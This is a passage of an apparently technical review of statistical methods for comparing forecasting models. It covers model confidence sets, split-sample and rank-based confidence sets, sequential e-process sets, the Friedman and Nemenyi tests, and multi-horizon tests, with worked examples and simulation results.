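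The DM test can reject in favor of the wrong model. In simulations with changing volatility, one year of data and a 5% level, it rejected in favor of the correct model in 0.5% of samples and the normal model in 10.1%. With ten years of data, the figures were 8.6% and 0.8%. Scoring the value-at-risk together with the expected shortfall, the average return on the days beyond the threshold, raised the ten-year power to 34%.

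The model confidence set has the same problem. The study compared five models using the max statistic and a 75% set, because higher confidence levels would have removed very few models. The table shows how often the procedure removed three of the models when returns had very fat tails.

| | 1% level, 251 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days | 10% level, 251 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
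| Correct model | 22% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Same volatility, normal distribution | 2% | 5% | 11% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Constant volatility | 59% | 86% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

At the 1% level and with one year of data, the procedure removed the correct model ten times as often as the version with the normal distribution. It still removed the correct model more often with 1,000 days of data. With 63 days, it removed the correct model in 49% of samples, almost twice the permitted 25%. It reliably removed the crude model that ignores changes in volatility. At the 10% level, where informative days are ten times as common, the results were in the right order throughout.

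A risk manager can therefore use the procedure to discard crude models, but catching a model that slightly understates extreme risk requires many years of data, and few financial series stay stable for that long.

### Settings that change the set

Besides the choice between the range and max statistics, the block length can move borderline models into or out of the set, so no block length is cautious for every model. The supplement by Hansen and colleagues shows both effects in its comparison of pooled forecasts of PCE inflation for 1984–1996. As the blocks lengthened from 6 to 9 to 12 months, the p-value of a forecast based on a common factor in interest rates rose from 0.029 to 0.085 to 0.161, and the forecast entered the 90% set. The p-value of a forecast that takes the median of many money-based predictions went from 0.181 to 0.223 to 0.095, and that forecast dropped out.

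How a researcher estimates the models can matter far more. The bootstrap requires stationary loss differentials, and estimating parameters on an expanding window can violate this requirement. The estimates become more precise as the window grows, which changes the expected loss differential between a large model and a small one. Hansen and colleagues therefore relied on rolling windows and put the expanding-window results in the supplement.

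Hansen and colleagues describe the results under rolling and expanding estimation as very similar, but they differ widely in some columns. For PCE inflation in 1970–1983, with blocks of 12 months, the 90% set contained 13 of the 19 forecasts under rolling estimation and only one under expanding estimation. For CPI inflation in the same years, it contained nine and three. Part of the difference is to be expected, because a model estimated on more data makes different forecasts. But a reader who sees only the set of one cannot tell how much of its small size comes from better forecasts and how much from a bootstrap whose assumptions fail. Hansen and colleagues advise caution whenever forecasts depend on estimated parameters, and a different test when the models are nested.

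### Thousands of models

Computing time has also limited the procedure. With 100 models, 1,000 periods and 5,000 bootstrap samples, the standard R package took 633 seconds in Kim and Ramdas's timings, while most of the other methods took a fraction of a second. With the range statistic, doubling the number of models multiplies the memory by four and the time by eight, because the software stores a table of all pairwise statistics for the real data and for every bootstrap sample, and searches the tables again each time it removes a model. Barde reviewed the 200 most cited studies that use the procedure and found a median of 11 models.

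His algorithm reverses the order of work. It starts with two models and adds the rest one at a time. A new model $m$ needs only its DM statistics against the models already present. The largest of these,

$$T_m=\max_i t_{mi},$$

is the number of standard errors by which $m$ trails its strongest rival, and it determines when $m$ would leave the loop: models with a larger $T$ leave earlier. The newcomer may also be a stronger rival for some model $k$ ranked below it, in which case $T_k$ rises to $t_{km}$.

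Once all the models have a rank, the algorithm goes through them again from best to worst to compute the p-values. In each bootstrap sample, the largest statistic in a group either involves the model just added or is the largest from the previous, smaller group, which is already stored, so the algorithm never needs the full table. Doubling the number of models now doubles the memory and multiplies the time by four. The method does not work for the max statistic, because a model's distance from the group average depends on which other models are still in the group.

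Barde proves that, as the sample grows, the algorithm gives inferior models the same ranks and p-values as the loop. In his simulations the two agreed exactly in all 3,200 comparisons with 250 periods and all 3,200 with 30. Those were easy cases because the models had equal variances and correlations, so a model's strongest rival was nearly always the one with the lowest average loss.

His application combined 50 volatility models, two distributions, 12 volatility measures and four correlation models into 4,800 forecasts of the joint volatility of ten stock indices, evaluated over 550 days. The algorithm took five minutes and 200 megabytes of memory. He estimates that the loop would have needed 24 hours and 483 gigabytes.

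A variant of the model confidence set lets users add models later without starting again, as White's Reality Check does. It updates the ranks and p-values together, so some of the p-values are approximate. With 250 periods, the resulting set differed in size from the exact one in 7% of simulations, usually by one or two models. That error is acceptable for a public archive of forecasts that receives new entries every month, but the p-value of a model close to the cut-off is worth calculating exactly.

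### What a large set means

In the calm period from 2011 to 2014, Barde's 90% set for forecasts one day ahead contained 303 of the 4,800 models. All 303 used the same correlation model, in which correlations change over time and respond differently to good and bad news, but between them they used all 12 volatility measures. So a set with hundreds of members can still be informative if the researcher looks at what its members have in common and what the removed models lacked.

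The 303 models are not necessarily equally good. The final test only failed to reject equality, although researchers often describe the members of a set as equivalent. In the simulations with 100 models, independent losses and the smallest non-zero gap, the set kept 60 models on average, although only one was best.

Another simulation by Hansen and colleagues shows that the model confidence set can keep a wrong model in small samples and exclude it in larger ones. The outcome depends on one variable, which explains half its variance, and the wrong regression uses a different variable whose correlation with the right one is 0.9. Its expected squared error is 19% higher than the right regression's, whatever the sample size. The simulation compared 12 regressions by their likelihood, and the 90% set included this wrong regression in 91% of samples with 50 observations, 55% with 100 and none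 with 500.

An evaluator can support a claim that models are nearly equal by reporting confidence intervals for the gaps between them. In the running example, the critical value of 2.73 for five models gives an interval of plus or minus 0.218 around each pairwise gap, and the ten intervals jointly cover the true gaps with 95% probability. C's disadvantage against A then lies between −0.06 and 0.38, and B's between −0.12 and 0.32, so either model could be almost a third worse than A even though both are in the set.

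A small set can also mislead. In the tail-risk simulations at the 1% level, the 75% set contained on average about 3.0 of the five models with 63 days of data and 3.9 with 251. The shorter record seemed more informative only because the procedure removed models by mistake, and the correct model was among those it removed most often.

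## Newer confidence sets for the best model

Since about 2020, statisticians have proposed several alternatives to the model confidence set. Most give up part of its guarantee to get smaller sets, but one strengthens the guarantee so that an evaluator can update the set whenever a new outcome arrives.

### Weak, pointwise and uniform coverage

The model confidence set aims for uniform coverage, which requires the set to contain all the best models together with the stated probability. Pointwise coverage requires it to contain each best model, considered separately, with that probability. Kim and Ramdas add weak coverage, which requires only that the set contain at least one of the best models with that probability. The three are equivalent when a single model is best.

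Suppose A and B are the only candidates and tie for best. If an evaluator runs a one-sided 5% test in each direction, the tests drop A in 5% of samples and B in another 5%, so the set has pointwise coverage of 95% but contains both models in only 90% of samples. Using a critical value of 1.96 instead of 1.645 raises uniform coverage to 95%. Keeping only the model with the lower average loss gives perfect weak coverage here, because either model is one of the best. But if B were worse than A by a tiny amount, this rule would keep the best model in barely more than half of samples. No sample can distinguish a tie from a tiny gap, so a procedure that guarantees weak coverage for gaps of every size must also provide pointwise coverage.

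The realistic choice is therefore between pointwise and uniform coverage. Pointwise coverage suits someone asking about one model, while uniform coverage suits someone who wants to conclude that every model outside the set is inferior. A central bank that wants to know whether its own forecast could be the best, for example, would choose pointwise coverage.

### One rival, chosen on half of the data

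To decide whether C could be the best model, an evaluator needs only one comparison, with C's strongest rival. If the evaluator finds that rival and tests it on the same data, though, the luck that made the rival look strong also inflates its lead over C. Kim and Ramdas avoid this by dividing the sample:

1. On one half of the data, find the rival with the largest lead over C, measured in standard errors.
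2. On the other half, run a one-sided 5% test of whether that rival has a lower expected loss than C.
3. Remove C if the test rejects.
4. Do the same for every other model. The models that remain form the confidence set.

In the running example, halving the sample raises the standard error of each gap from 0.08 to 0.113. If both halves had the same average losses as the full sample, B, C, D and E would trail A by 0.88, 1.41, 2.12 and 3.54 standard errors. The critical value is 1.645, so the set would contain A, B and C.

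The method remains valid with very many models because its validity does not depend on which rival the evaluator picks. If C is one of the best models, no rival has a lower expected loss, so the null hypothesis is true for any pick. The pick also uses none of the data in the test, so the test is an ordinary comparison of two forecasts, and its critical value is 1.645 with five candidates or five thousand. Kim and Ramdas prove that the error guarantee holds however fast the number of models grows with the sample, assuming little more than a finite variance for the loss differentials.

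A poor pick does reduce power. Suppose a model trails the best by 0.2. A rival that trails the best by 0.05 is still a good pick, because it leads the model by 0.15, and the evaluator will seldom pick a rival that trails by 1. The harm comes from rivals in between, which are good enough to come first by luck in one half but too close to the model to beat it in the other. If there are $k$ of them and each half has $n$ observations, the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect is proportional to

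$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\log k)}{n}}.$$

Kim and Ramdas prove that no valid method can improve on this rate. The standard errors in step 1 also matter. In a simulation where 98 of 100 models had very noisy losses, choosing the rival with the lowest average loss excluded an inferior model in only 4% to 5% of samples. Using standard errors to choose the rival excluded it in 12% to 84% of samples, depending on the correlation between models.

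Splitting the data loses too much power to be worthwhile when the list of models is short. If the gaps in the running example were the true ones, the method would remove D in about 60% of new samples. The model confidence set would remove it in about 67%, despite its stronger coverage guarantee. Using each model as the benchmark in turn, which also has pointwise coverage, would remove it in at least 80%. The result of the split method also depends on how the evaluator divides the data. Averaging the test statistic over ten random splits reduces this dependence and recovers some of the lost power.

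Kim and Ramdas, who reject the proof behind the model confidence set, also give two versions with uniform coverage. The simpler one divides the 5% level by the number of models. In simulations with 100 models, of which 2 to 20 tied for best, it contained all the best ones in over 99% of samples, so it was too cautious. The two-step version corrects only for models that might be among the best:

1. Run the split-sample test for every model on the second half of the data alone, at the level $1/\sqrt n$, and count the survivors.
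2. Run it again for every model on the full sample, at 5% divided by that count.

This lowered coverage to about 96%. In the running example, with 400 periods and the same averages in every part of the sample, A, B and C survive the first step, so the final critical value is 2.13. D, at 2.12 standard errors, is just below that and stays in the set, whereas the model confidence set removed it.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

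Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, ask which ranks each candidate could have. They apply their method to American neighbourhoods, ranked by measures of economic mobility, and to countries, ranked by academic achievement. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, present software for the method and explain the steps, which for forecast C are as follows:

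1. Compute a confidence interval for the gap between C and each rival, wide enough that all the intervals hold together with 95% probability. To find the critical value, the computer draws normal variables with the estimated covariances and records the largest gap in each draw, in standard errors.
2. Count the rivals that are significantly better than C and those that are significantly worse.
3. C's best possible rank is one plus the number of better rivals. Its worst possible rank is the number of candidates minus the number of worse rivals.

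In the running example the critical value is 2.44.

| Forecast | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | A | none | 2 to 5 |
| E | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |

A, B and C could each rank first, so they form the confidence set for the best forecast. Each rank interval holds with 95% probability on its own. The range critical value of 2.73 makes all five hold jointly with that probability, and here it leaves them unchanged. The joint intervals also provide information that the model confidence set does not. For example, they rule out only E from the best two forecasts.

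If the only question is which forecast is best, one-sided intervals are enough, and the method reduces to making each model the benchmark in turn. Like that approach, it is weak on long lists. Mogstad and colleagues find informative rankings for the 50 most populous commuting zones, but much less informative ones for all zones or for smaller areas such as counties.

The procedure assumes only that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples and that their covariances can be estimated consistently. The observations need not be independent, so a forecaster could supply average losses and their long-run covariance matrix, although this matrix is hard to estimate when there are many models and few periods.

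### A weighted average of rivals

Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, try to avoid wasting half of the data. One way is to leave out a single period, find the model's best rival in the other periods, compare the two in the omitted period, repeat this for every period and add up the differences. The sum may not be normally distributed, because when several rivals nearly tie, changing one observation can switch the choice of rival in many of the comparisons at once. In a simulation with 50 tied models and 100 observations, its distribution was skewed and had an irregular tail.

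Their solution is to compare the model with a weighted average of all its rivals. In period $i$, rival $s$ receives a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\bar L_s^{(-i)}\big),$$

where $\bar L_s^{(-i)}$ is its average loss over the other periods. The idea comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Here the weights ensure that no single period has much influence on the comparison. If $\lambda$ is zero, all rivals count equally. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight shifts to the leader. In the running example with $\lambda=5$, the composite rival for C is 49% A, 30% B, 15% D and 7% E. With 400 independent periods, C trails its composite by about one standard error and D trails its own by more than two, so the set again contains A, B and C. With $\lambda=20$, C's composite would be 87% A.

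The theory requires $\lambda$ to grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size, so 20 would be too large for 400 periods. Zhang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the data by doubling a small starting value until a measure of instability becomes too large. They also assume independent observations, bounded losses, and a covariance matrix that is not close to singular, which rules out nearly identical candidates. CRAN's *Package {argminCS}*, which documents software for the method, also specifies independent and identically distributed data. The set has pointwise coverage.

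### Error rates and power

Kim and Ramdas compared these methods in the simulations that showed the low power of the model confidence set. The table shows how often each method excluded one inferior model at the 5% level. In each cell, the first number is for uncorrelated losses, and the second is for losses with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring models on the list. The last column gives the highest rate at which each method excluded that model when it was one of the best.

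| Method | One best model, 99 slightly worse | Rivals gradually worse | Three best models, 96 very poor | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split sample, one split | 23%, 93% | 37%, 93% | 21%, 48% | 5.1% |
| Split sample, ten splits | 31%, 99% | 59%, 99% | 30%, 70% | 5.4% |
| Rank intervals | 23%, 98% | 36%, 98% | 7%, 38% | 0.6% |
| Weighted rival | 10%, 18% | 43%, 69% | 43%, 79% | 7.3% |

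The rank intervals do badly in the last design because the 96 very poor models raise the critical value and are not removed first. The weighted rival does well there because it gives those models almost no weight and averages the three best ones, which reduces noise. With one best model and 99 slightly worse ones, most of the weight goes to models no better than the one under test, so the test has little to detect.

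The weighted method's power in the last design comes with a false exclusion rate of 6.7% to 7.3% instead of 5%. In a separate experiment, the excess did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 to 5,000 observations. In another, the weighted method had the highest power of all the methods with 10 candidates, but its power fell almost to the 5% error rate as the number of candidates grew to 1,000.

On the two student competitions, the weighted method kept about 33 and 25 models and the rank intervals kept 39 and 29, far more than the split-sample test. Kim and Ramdas designed both the split-sample test and the simulations, so the comparison may favor their method, but the pattern agrees with the theory. The split-sample test looks like the best of the three for long lists of similar models and independent observations.

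### Updating the set as outcomes arrive

All the procedures so far assume that the evaluator fixes the sample in advance and tests once. Forecasters usually look at the results each month instead, and may stop comparing once one model seems clearly worse. If two forecasts are equally good, a 5% test repeated at five evenly spaced dates rejects at least once in 14% of samples, and at ten dates in 19%. If testing continues indefinitely, the probability of at least one rejection approaches 100%.

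Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, construct sets that allow for this. Their guarantee is

$$P\big(\mathcal M^*_t\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M}_t\ \text{ for all } t\ge1\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $\mathcal M^*_t$ is the best set at date $t$ and $\widehat{\mathcal M}_t$ the confidence set. The probability covers all dates together, so the evaluator can look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. It also holds in finite samples, without a bootstrap.

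The method treats testing as betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, period after period, that model $i$ is worse than model $j$. After $t$ periods the gambler's wealth is

$$E_{ij,t}=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_s\,d_{ij,s}\big),$$

where $d_{ij,s}$ is the loss differential and $\lambda_s$ the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the outcome. For Brier scores, the differential lies between −1 and 1 and $\lambda_s$ can be at most one half. With a bet of one quarter, a differential of 0.4 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 and a differential of −0.4 multiplies it by 0.9.

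If model $i$ is at least as good as $j$, the gambler cannot expect to make money. Statisticians call such a wealth record an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the probability under the null hypothesis that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If it reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than one dollar on average, which the definition rules out. An evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every period and reject the null hypothesis the first time it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection.

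With many models, the evaluator has a separate e-process for every ordered pair and combines them in two steps. The first step tests whether model $i$ is at least as good as all its rivals by averaging its e-processes against them, which amounts to dividing the dollar equally among the bets. The second step corrects for testing every model. For each group of models that includes $i$, the evaluator averages the first-step averages of its members, and the lowest result across these groups is the adjusted value for $i$. The confidence set excludes $i$ if this value is at least $1/\alpha$.

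In the running example, suppose that there are 400 independent periods, that no loss differential can exceed 8, and that every bet is the largest allowed, one sixteenth. The wealth from betting against D is then about 50 dollars with A as the rival, 4 with B, 1 with C and almost nothing with E, for an average of about 15. The correction lowers this to about 4, because it averages D's result with the much smaller ones for A, B and C. E's adjusted value is about 150. The threshold for exclusion at the 95% level is 20, so the set excludes E and keeps A, B, C and D. The fixed-sample procedure also removed D, which shows that being free to look at the results at any time reduces power. Averaging also loses power when the list of models is long. If only one of 48 rivals provides evidence against a model, the wealth from that bet has to reach at least 480 dollars before a 90% set can exclude the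 model.

### What "best" means over time

Arnold and colleagues do not assume that expected gaps in loss stay constant, so they have to define the best models anew. Let $\mu_{ij,t}$ be the expected loss differential in period $t$ given everything known in the period before, and let $\Delta_{ij,t}$ be its average over the first $t$ periods. They give three definitions:

- Model $i$ is strongly superior if $\mu_{ij,t}\le0$ for every rival in every period.
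- It is uniformly weakly superior if $\Delta_{ij,t}\le0$ for every rival at every date, so that it may lose in some periods as long as it is never behind on average.
- It is weakly superior at date $t$ if $\Delta_{ij,t}\le0$ for every rival at that date.

A forecaster who is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays may meet the middle condition but not the strong one. Under either condition, there may be no best model. A weakly superior model always exists, but which model that is can change over time, and a model that has left the set can return. For the weak definition, the evaluator inverts the bets into a confidence region for the average gaps that holds at all dates.

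The main simulation has 49 forecasters who each predict the next value of a random walk with a normal distribution. They combine seven degrees of bias with seven errors in the variance, and only the ideal forecaster has neither. Arnold and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of whole distributions. After 1,000 periods the 90% sequential set contained 8.4 forecasters on average, or 10.0 when the ideal forecaster did worse on Sundays. The set never excluded the ideal forecaster in 1,000 runs, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be. The ordinary model confidence set was usually smaller, but with repeated use its coverage fell from the nominal 90% to about 80%.

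### Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts

Arnold and colleagues used monitoring to compare six one-week-ahead forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States from June 2020 to March 2024. They built separate 90% confidence sets of strongly superior models for different quantiles of the predicted distribution. By the end, the method had excluded three of the six models at the 10%, 30% and 50% quantiles, and two at the 70% quantile. Two forecasts that combine many other models stayed in every set throughout. One of them used only the ten models with the best recent record, but the method detected no difference between the two.

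A naive forecast based on the latest number of deaths stayed in the confidence set longer than PSI-draft, one of the two epidemiological models. Arnold and colleagues argue that health officials could have dropped PSI-draft early in the pandemic. The other epidemiological model would probably have left the set by the end of 2021, about a year and a half after the comparison began. That is slow for an emergency, but the evaluator could have acted on the result the day it appeared.

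The other study covers wind gust forecasts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to mid-2023. It compares the raw output of a weather model with eight methods of correcting it, all fitted to data from before 2016. The weather model later had three major updates, so Arnold and colleagues used the weak definition. With losses averaged over all stations, two corrections based on neural networks stayed in the set throughout, and the raw forecast was the first to be excluded.

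Results for individual stations were less consistent. At 56 stations, models left the set and almost never returned. At another 55, some models returned towards the end, and at the remaining 55, at least one model left and returned repeatedly. Several of the returns followed the last update, in early 2021. At the lighthouse in Kiel, three methods were out of the set for long periods before becoming competitive again. A single test at the end of the sample might not have detected their earlier inferiority.

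### Dependent and unbounded losses

Forecast losses are often correlated over time, but both Kim and Ramdas and Zhang and colleagues assume independent observations. With correlated losses, the split-sample test needs a long-run standard error instead of the ordinary one. The two halves of the sample are also no longer independent, so some of the luck in choosing the rival on one half carries over into the test on the other. Random splits strengthen this dependence by putting neighbouring months into different halves.

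*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (Takatsu and Kuchibhotla, 2025) studies split-sample confidence sets for a wide class of problems and handles dependence between the halves by leaving a gap of $r$ unused periods between them. The bound on the probability of missing the best solution then has an extra term, $\beta(r)$, which measures the remaining dependence between the halves and is zero if observations more than $r$ periods apart are independent. For optimal forecasts three months ahead with independent shocks, a gap of two months is enough and loses little data. Persistent losses need a longer gap. The halves must also be contiguous, so the evaluator can't gain power by averaging many random splits.

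Sequential sets handle dependence more naturally, because the null hypothesis already refers to expected loss given the past. But the theory assumes that each forecast uses information up to the period just before the outcome. When forecasts are made three months ahead, news arriving before the outcome can reveal which of two equally good forecasts will do better this time, so the bets are no longer fair.

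The sequential method also needs a limit on how extreme the loss differentials can be, and squared errors have no such limit. Arnold and colleagues show that the method still works when the differentials have light enough tails, but many financial series don't meet that condition. For the continuous ranked probability score, they divide each differential by its largest possible size, which is known once both forecasts have been issued. Every period then has the same maximum influence on the result, but the forecast that is best under the rescaled loss may not be best under the original one.

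*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) extends sequential sets to models that must first meet a coverage requirement. Its method keeps every model that might meet the requirement and that scores no worse than the best model certain to meet it. The guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops.

For a dozen macroeconomic forecasts with a few hundred dependent squared errors, none of these methods clearly improves on the model confidence set with a block bootstrap. Rank intervals with a long-run covariance matrix come closest, and they also give a range of plausible ranks for each forecast. The split-sample test is more attractive for hundreds of similar models with a long record and little dependence. The sequential set is more attractive when an organisation reviews its forecasts every week and their scores are bounded.

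## Comparisons over many series, variables and horizons

Forecasting studies often compare the same models on several targets, such as eight stock markets or twenty economic variables, and at several horizons. Building a separate model confidence set for each target brings back the multiple-testing problem, because each 90% set may miss one of the best models in 10% of samples. With 24 such sets and independent errors, the chance that every set contains all its best models could be as low as 8%.

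### Counting the sets that keep a model

Researchers often summarize such comparisons by counting the sets that contain each model. Zhao and Qiao (2026), in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, propose a neural network that makes a limited correction to the forecast from HAR, the standard volatility regression. They compare it with six other models on eight stock indices, 1, 5 and 22 days ahead. They score the forecasts once on all trading days and once on days when all eight markets were open, which gives 48 sets for squared error. Their model is in 47 of them. The table gives each model's average squared error on all trading days and the number of sets that contain it.

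| | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days | Sets (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network without HAR | 0.1627 | 0.2242 | 0.2571 | 48 |
| HAR with network correction (new) | 0.1588 | 0.2140 | 0.2452 | 47 |
| Recurrent graph network | 0.1650 | 0.2292 | 0.2595 | 44 |
| HAR | 0.1615 | 0.2139 | 0.2480 | 35 |
| HAR plus other markets' latest values | 0.1669 | 0.2271 | 0.2535 | 30 |
| HAR plus other markets' averages | 0.1647 | 0.2300 | 0.3306 | 29 |
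| Graph network | 0.1851 | 0.2470 | 0.2625 | 23 |

A network that does not use HAR is in all 48 sets, although its average error is higher than HAR's at every horizon. The likely reason is the same one that kept the erratic forecast R in the set while the steadier forecast Q dropped out. The new model starts from HAR's forecast, so the two models' losses move together and a small gap between them is easy to detect. One day ahead, the new model is significantly better than HAR in five of the eight markets. It is not significantly better than the attention network in any market, though the average gap between those two is larger.

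The sets contain 5.3 of the seven models on average, so inclusion in one does little to distinguish a model. The 48 results are also not separate pieces of evidence, because the second 24 use the same forecasts, scored on a subset of the same days.

Exclusions are more informative. If a model were among the best in every case, 90% sets would wrongly exclude it in at most 10% of cases on average, even if the cases are dependent. HAR is missing from six of the eight one-day-ahead sets for all trading days, compared with at most 0.8 expected by chance. It is therefore very unlikely to be among the best models in all eight markets at that horizon.

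To be 90% confident that all 24 sets contain their best models, a researcher could apply the Bonferroni correction and drop a model only if its MCS p-value is below 0.10/24, or 0.4%, which would make the sets even larger. Zhao and Qiao used 1,000 bootstrap samples, so a p-value of 0.4% would depend on only four of them.

Their pairwise tests are better evidence for the new model. They compared it with each rival on all trading days and applied Holm's correction to the six tests for each market and horizon. Of the 144 tests on squared error, 27 significantly favour the new model and none favours a rival. The correction does not cover the 24 combinations of market and horizon together. Applying Holm's method to all 24 comparisons with HAR would leave four of the six significant gains over HAR. The gains are small, as the new model's average error is 1.7% below HAR's one day ahead and 1.1% below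 it 22 days ahead.

A study can also report results for only some of its targets. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, forecast 20 US variables but focus on eight, including three interest-rate spreads on which their models did notably better than the benchmark. Counting how many of the 20 variables' model confidence sets include each model would avoid that selection. If one model were best for all 20 variables and the sets were independent, it would be missing from five or more of the 90% sets in about 4% of samples. A model missing from five sets is therefore probably not best for every variable. However, a model can be in all 20 sets without being best for any variable.

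### Ranking the models on every series

Another approach treats each series as one observation. The evaluator ranks the models on each series, with 1 for the lowest loss, and compares their average ranks. Suppose that the five forecasting methods in the running example also produce forecasts for nine more series:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
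| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.4 |

The Friedman test, named after the economist Milton Friedman, asks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if every ordering were equally likely on every series. With $k$ models, $N$ series and average ranks $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

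$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

If the methods are equally good, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Here it is 18.2, well above the 5% critical value of 9.49, so the evaluator concludes that the methods differ.

Nemenyi's test then finds which pairs differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

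$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

If models are ranked at random, the difference between two models' ranks on one series has variance $k(k+1)/6$. The square root is therefore the standard error of the difference between two average ranks. The multiplier $q_\alpha$ is the critical value that the range statistic uses, 2.73 for five models. With ten series the critical difference is 1.93, so A and B are significantly better than E. The gap between A and D is 1.9, just below the critical difference, so it is not significant.

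### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began, compare many forecasting methods on large collections of series. The organisers of the third relied on descriptive statistics, and Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) retested their findings in *The M3 Competition*. The paper introduced multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) to the evaluation of economic forecasts. Each method gets an interval of half a critical difference on either side of its average rank, and a method is significantly worse than the best-ranked one if their intervals do not overlap. In the example, A's interval (0.84 to 2.76) overlaps D's (2.74 to 4.66), so only E is significantly worse than A.

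Koning and colleagues confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others and that complex methods were not more accurate than simple ones. But they found no proof of another of the competition's conclusions, that a combination of methods is better than the methods it combines.

The organisers of the M4 and M5 competitions also used MCB. With 20 methods, the critical difference is 9.4 ranks for ten series, 0.54 for the 3,003 series of M3, 0.14 for the 42,840 of M5 and 0.09 for the 100,000 of M4. With so many series, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than the test result.

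Teams in the M5 competition forecast Walmart's unit sales. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports an error score of 0.520 for the winner and 0.671 for the best benchmark, an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model. Only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

The rank tests also assume that the series are independent. In M5, 30,490 of the series each record the sales of one product in one shop, and the other 12,350 are totals of those sales. All the forecasts covered the same 28 days, so one unusual week could affect thousands of ranks. In the example, adding nine near-copies of every series would reduce the critical difference from 1.93 to 0.61. C would then be significantly worse than both A and B, although the copies would add almost no new information.

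### What an average rank measures

A model's average rank is 1 plus the sum, over its rivals, of the share of series on which each one beats it, so A's average of 1.8 means these shares add up to 0.8. Some descriptions, such as R-bloggers' *Accuracy of forecasting methods*, loosely treat the test as a comparison of median errors. But suppose X has losses of 1, 5 and 9 on three series and Y has losses of 6, 4 and 8. Y has the better average rank because it wins on two of the three series, yet its median loss is 6 and X's is 5.

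Ranks can combine series measured in different units, such as tonnes and dollars, and they prevent one extreme series from dominating the result. However, they do not reflect the size of the differences. Suppose model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on nine series and 0.50 higher on the tenth. A's average rank is 1.1 and B's is 1.9, a significant difference, but B's average loss is lower by 0.041, so a retailer that pays for its errors should prefer B.

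The choice also changes the weight of each series. M5's official score weighted twelve levels of aggregation equally, so the single series of total sales counted for one twelfth of the result, as did all the product-by-shop series together. In an average rank over all 42,840 series, total sales counts for 1/42,840 and the product-by-shop series together count for 71%.

### When a third model changes the verdict

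Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Francesca Mangili objected in 2016 that, in a test based on average ranks, whether two models differ significantly can depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model A beats model B on 25 of 30 series. With only these two models, the gap in average rank is 0.67 and the critical difference is 0.36, so A is significantly better. Adding three models that rank below both on every series leaves the gap at 0.67 but raises the critical difference to 1.11, so A is no longer significantly better.

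Adding models can also make a difference significant. If only A and B are compared and A beats B on 20 of 30 series, their mean ranks differ by 0.33, which is not significant. If three new models rank between A and B on those 20 series and behind both on the other 10, the difference grows to 2.33 and becomes highly significant, although the forecasts from A and B are unchanged.

The test can also reject too often. Suppose two equally good models are each the best of five on a random half of the series and the worst on the other half. The gap between their average ranks varies more than the formula assumes, so with many series the test wrongly finds a difference in about 13% of samples.

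Benavoli and his co-authors recommend comparing each pair of methods using only that pair's results, with the sign test or Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. The sign test counts wins. Wilcoxon's test also ranks the differences by size, so the losses must be on a comparable scale. Average ranks are defensible as a description of where each method stands within a particular set of competitors. Because that set depends on who enters, claims about two specific methods should come from a direct comparison.

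### Better at every horizon, or better on average

Forecasters often compare two models with a separate DM test at each horizon, and the results can be hard to reconcile. In *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, Quaedvlieg (2019) proposes two ways to test all the horizons together. A model has uniform superiority if its expected loss is lower at every horizon. It has average superiority if a weighted average of its expected losses across horizons is lower, so better forecasts at one horizon can offset worse ones at another.

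The test for average superiority is a DM test on the weighted average of the loss differentials. An evaluator with many models can average each model's losses in the same way and build an ordinary model confidence set from the averages. Losses usually grow with the horizon, so equal weights give the longest horizons the most influence.

For uniform superiority, the test statistic is the smallest of the DM statistics:

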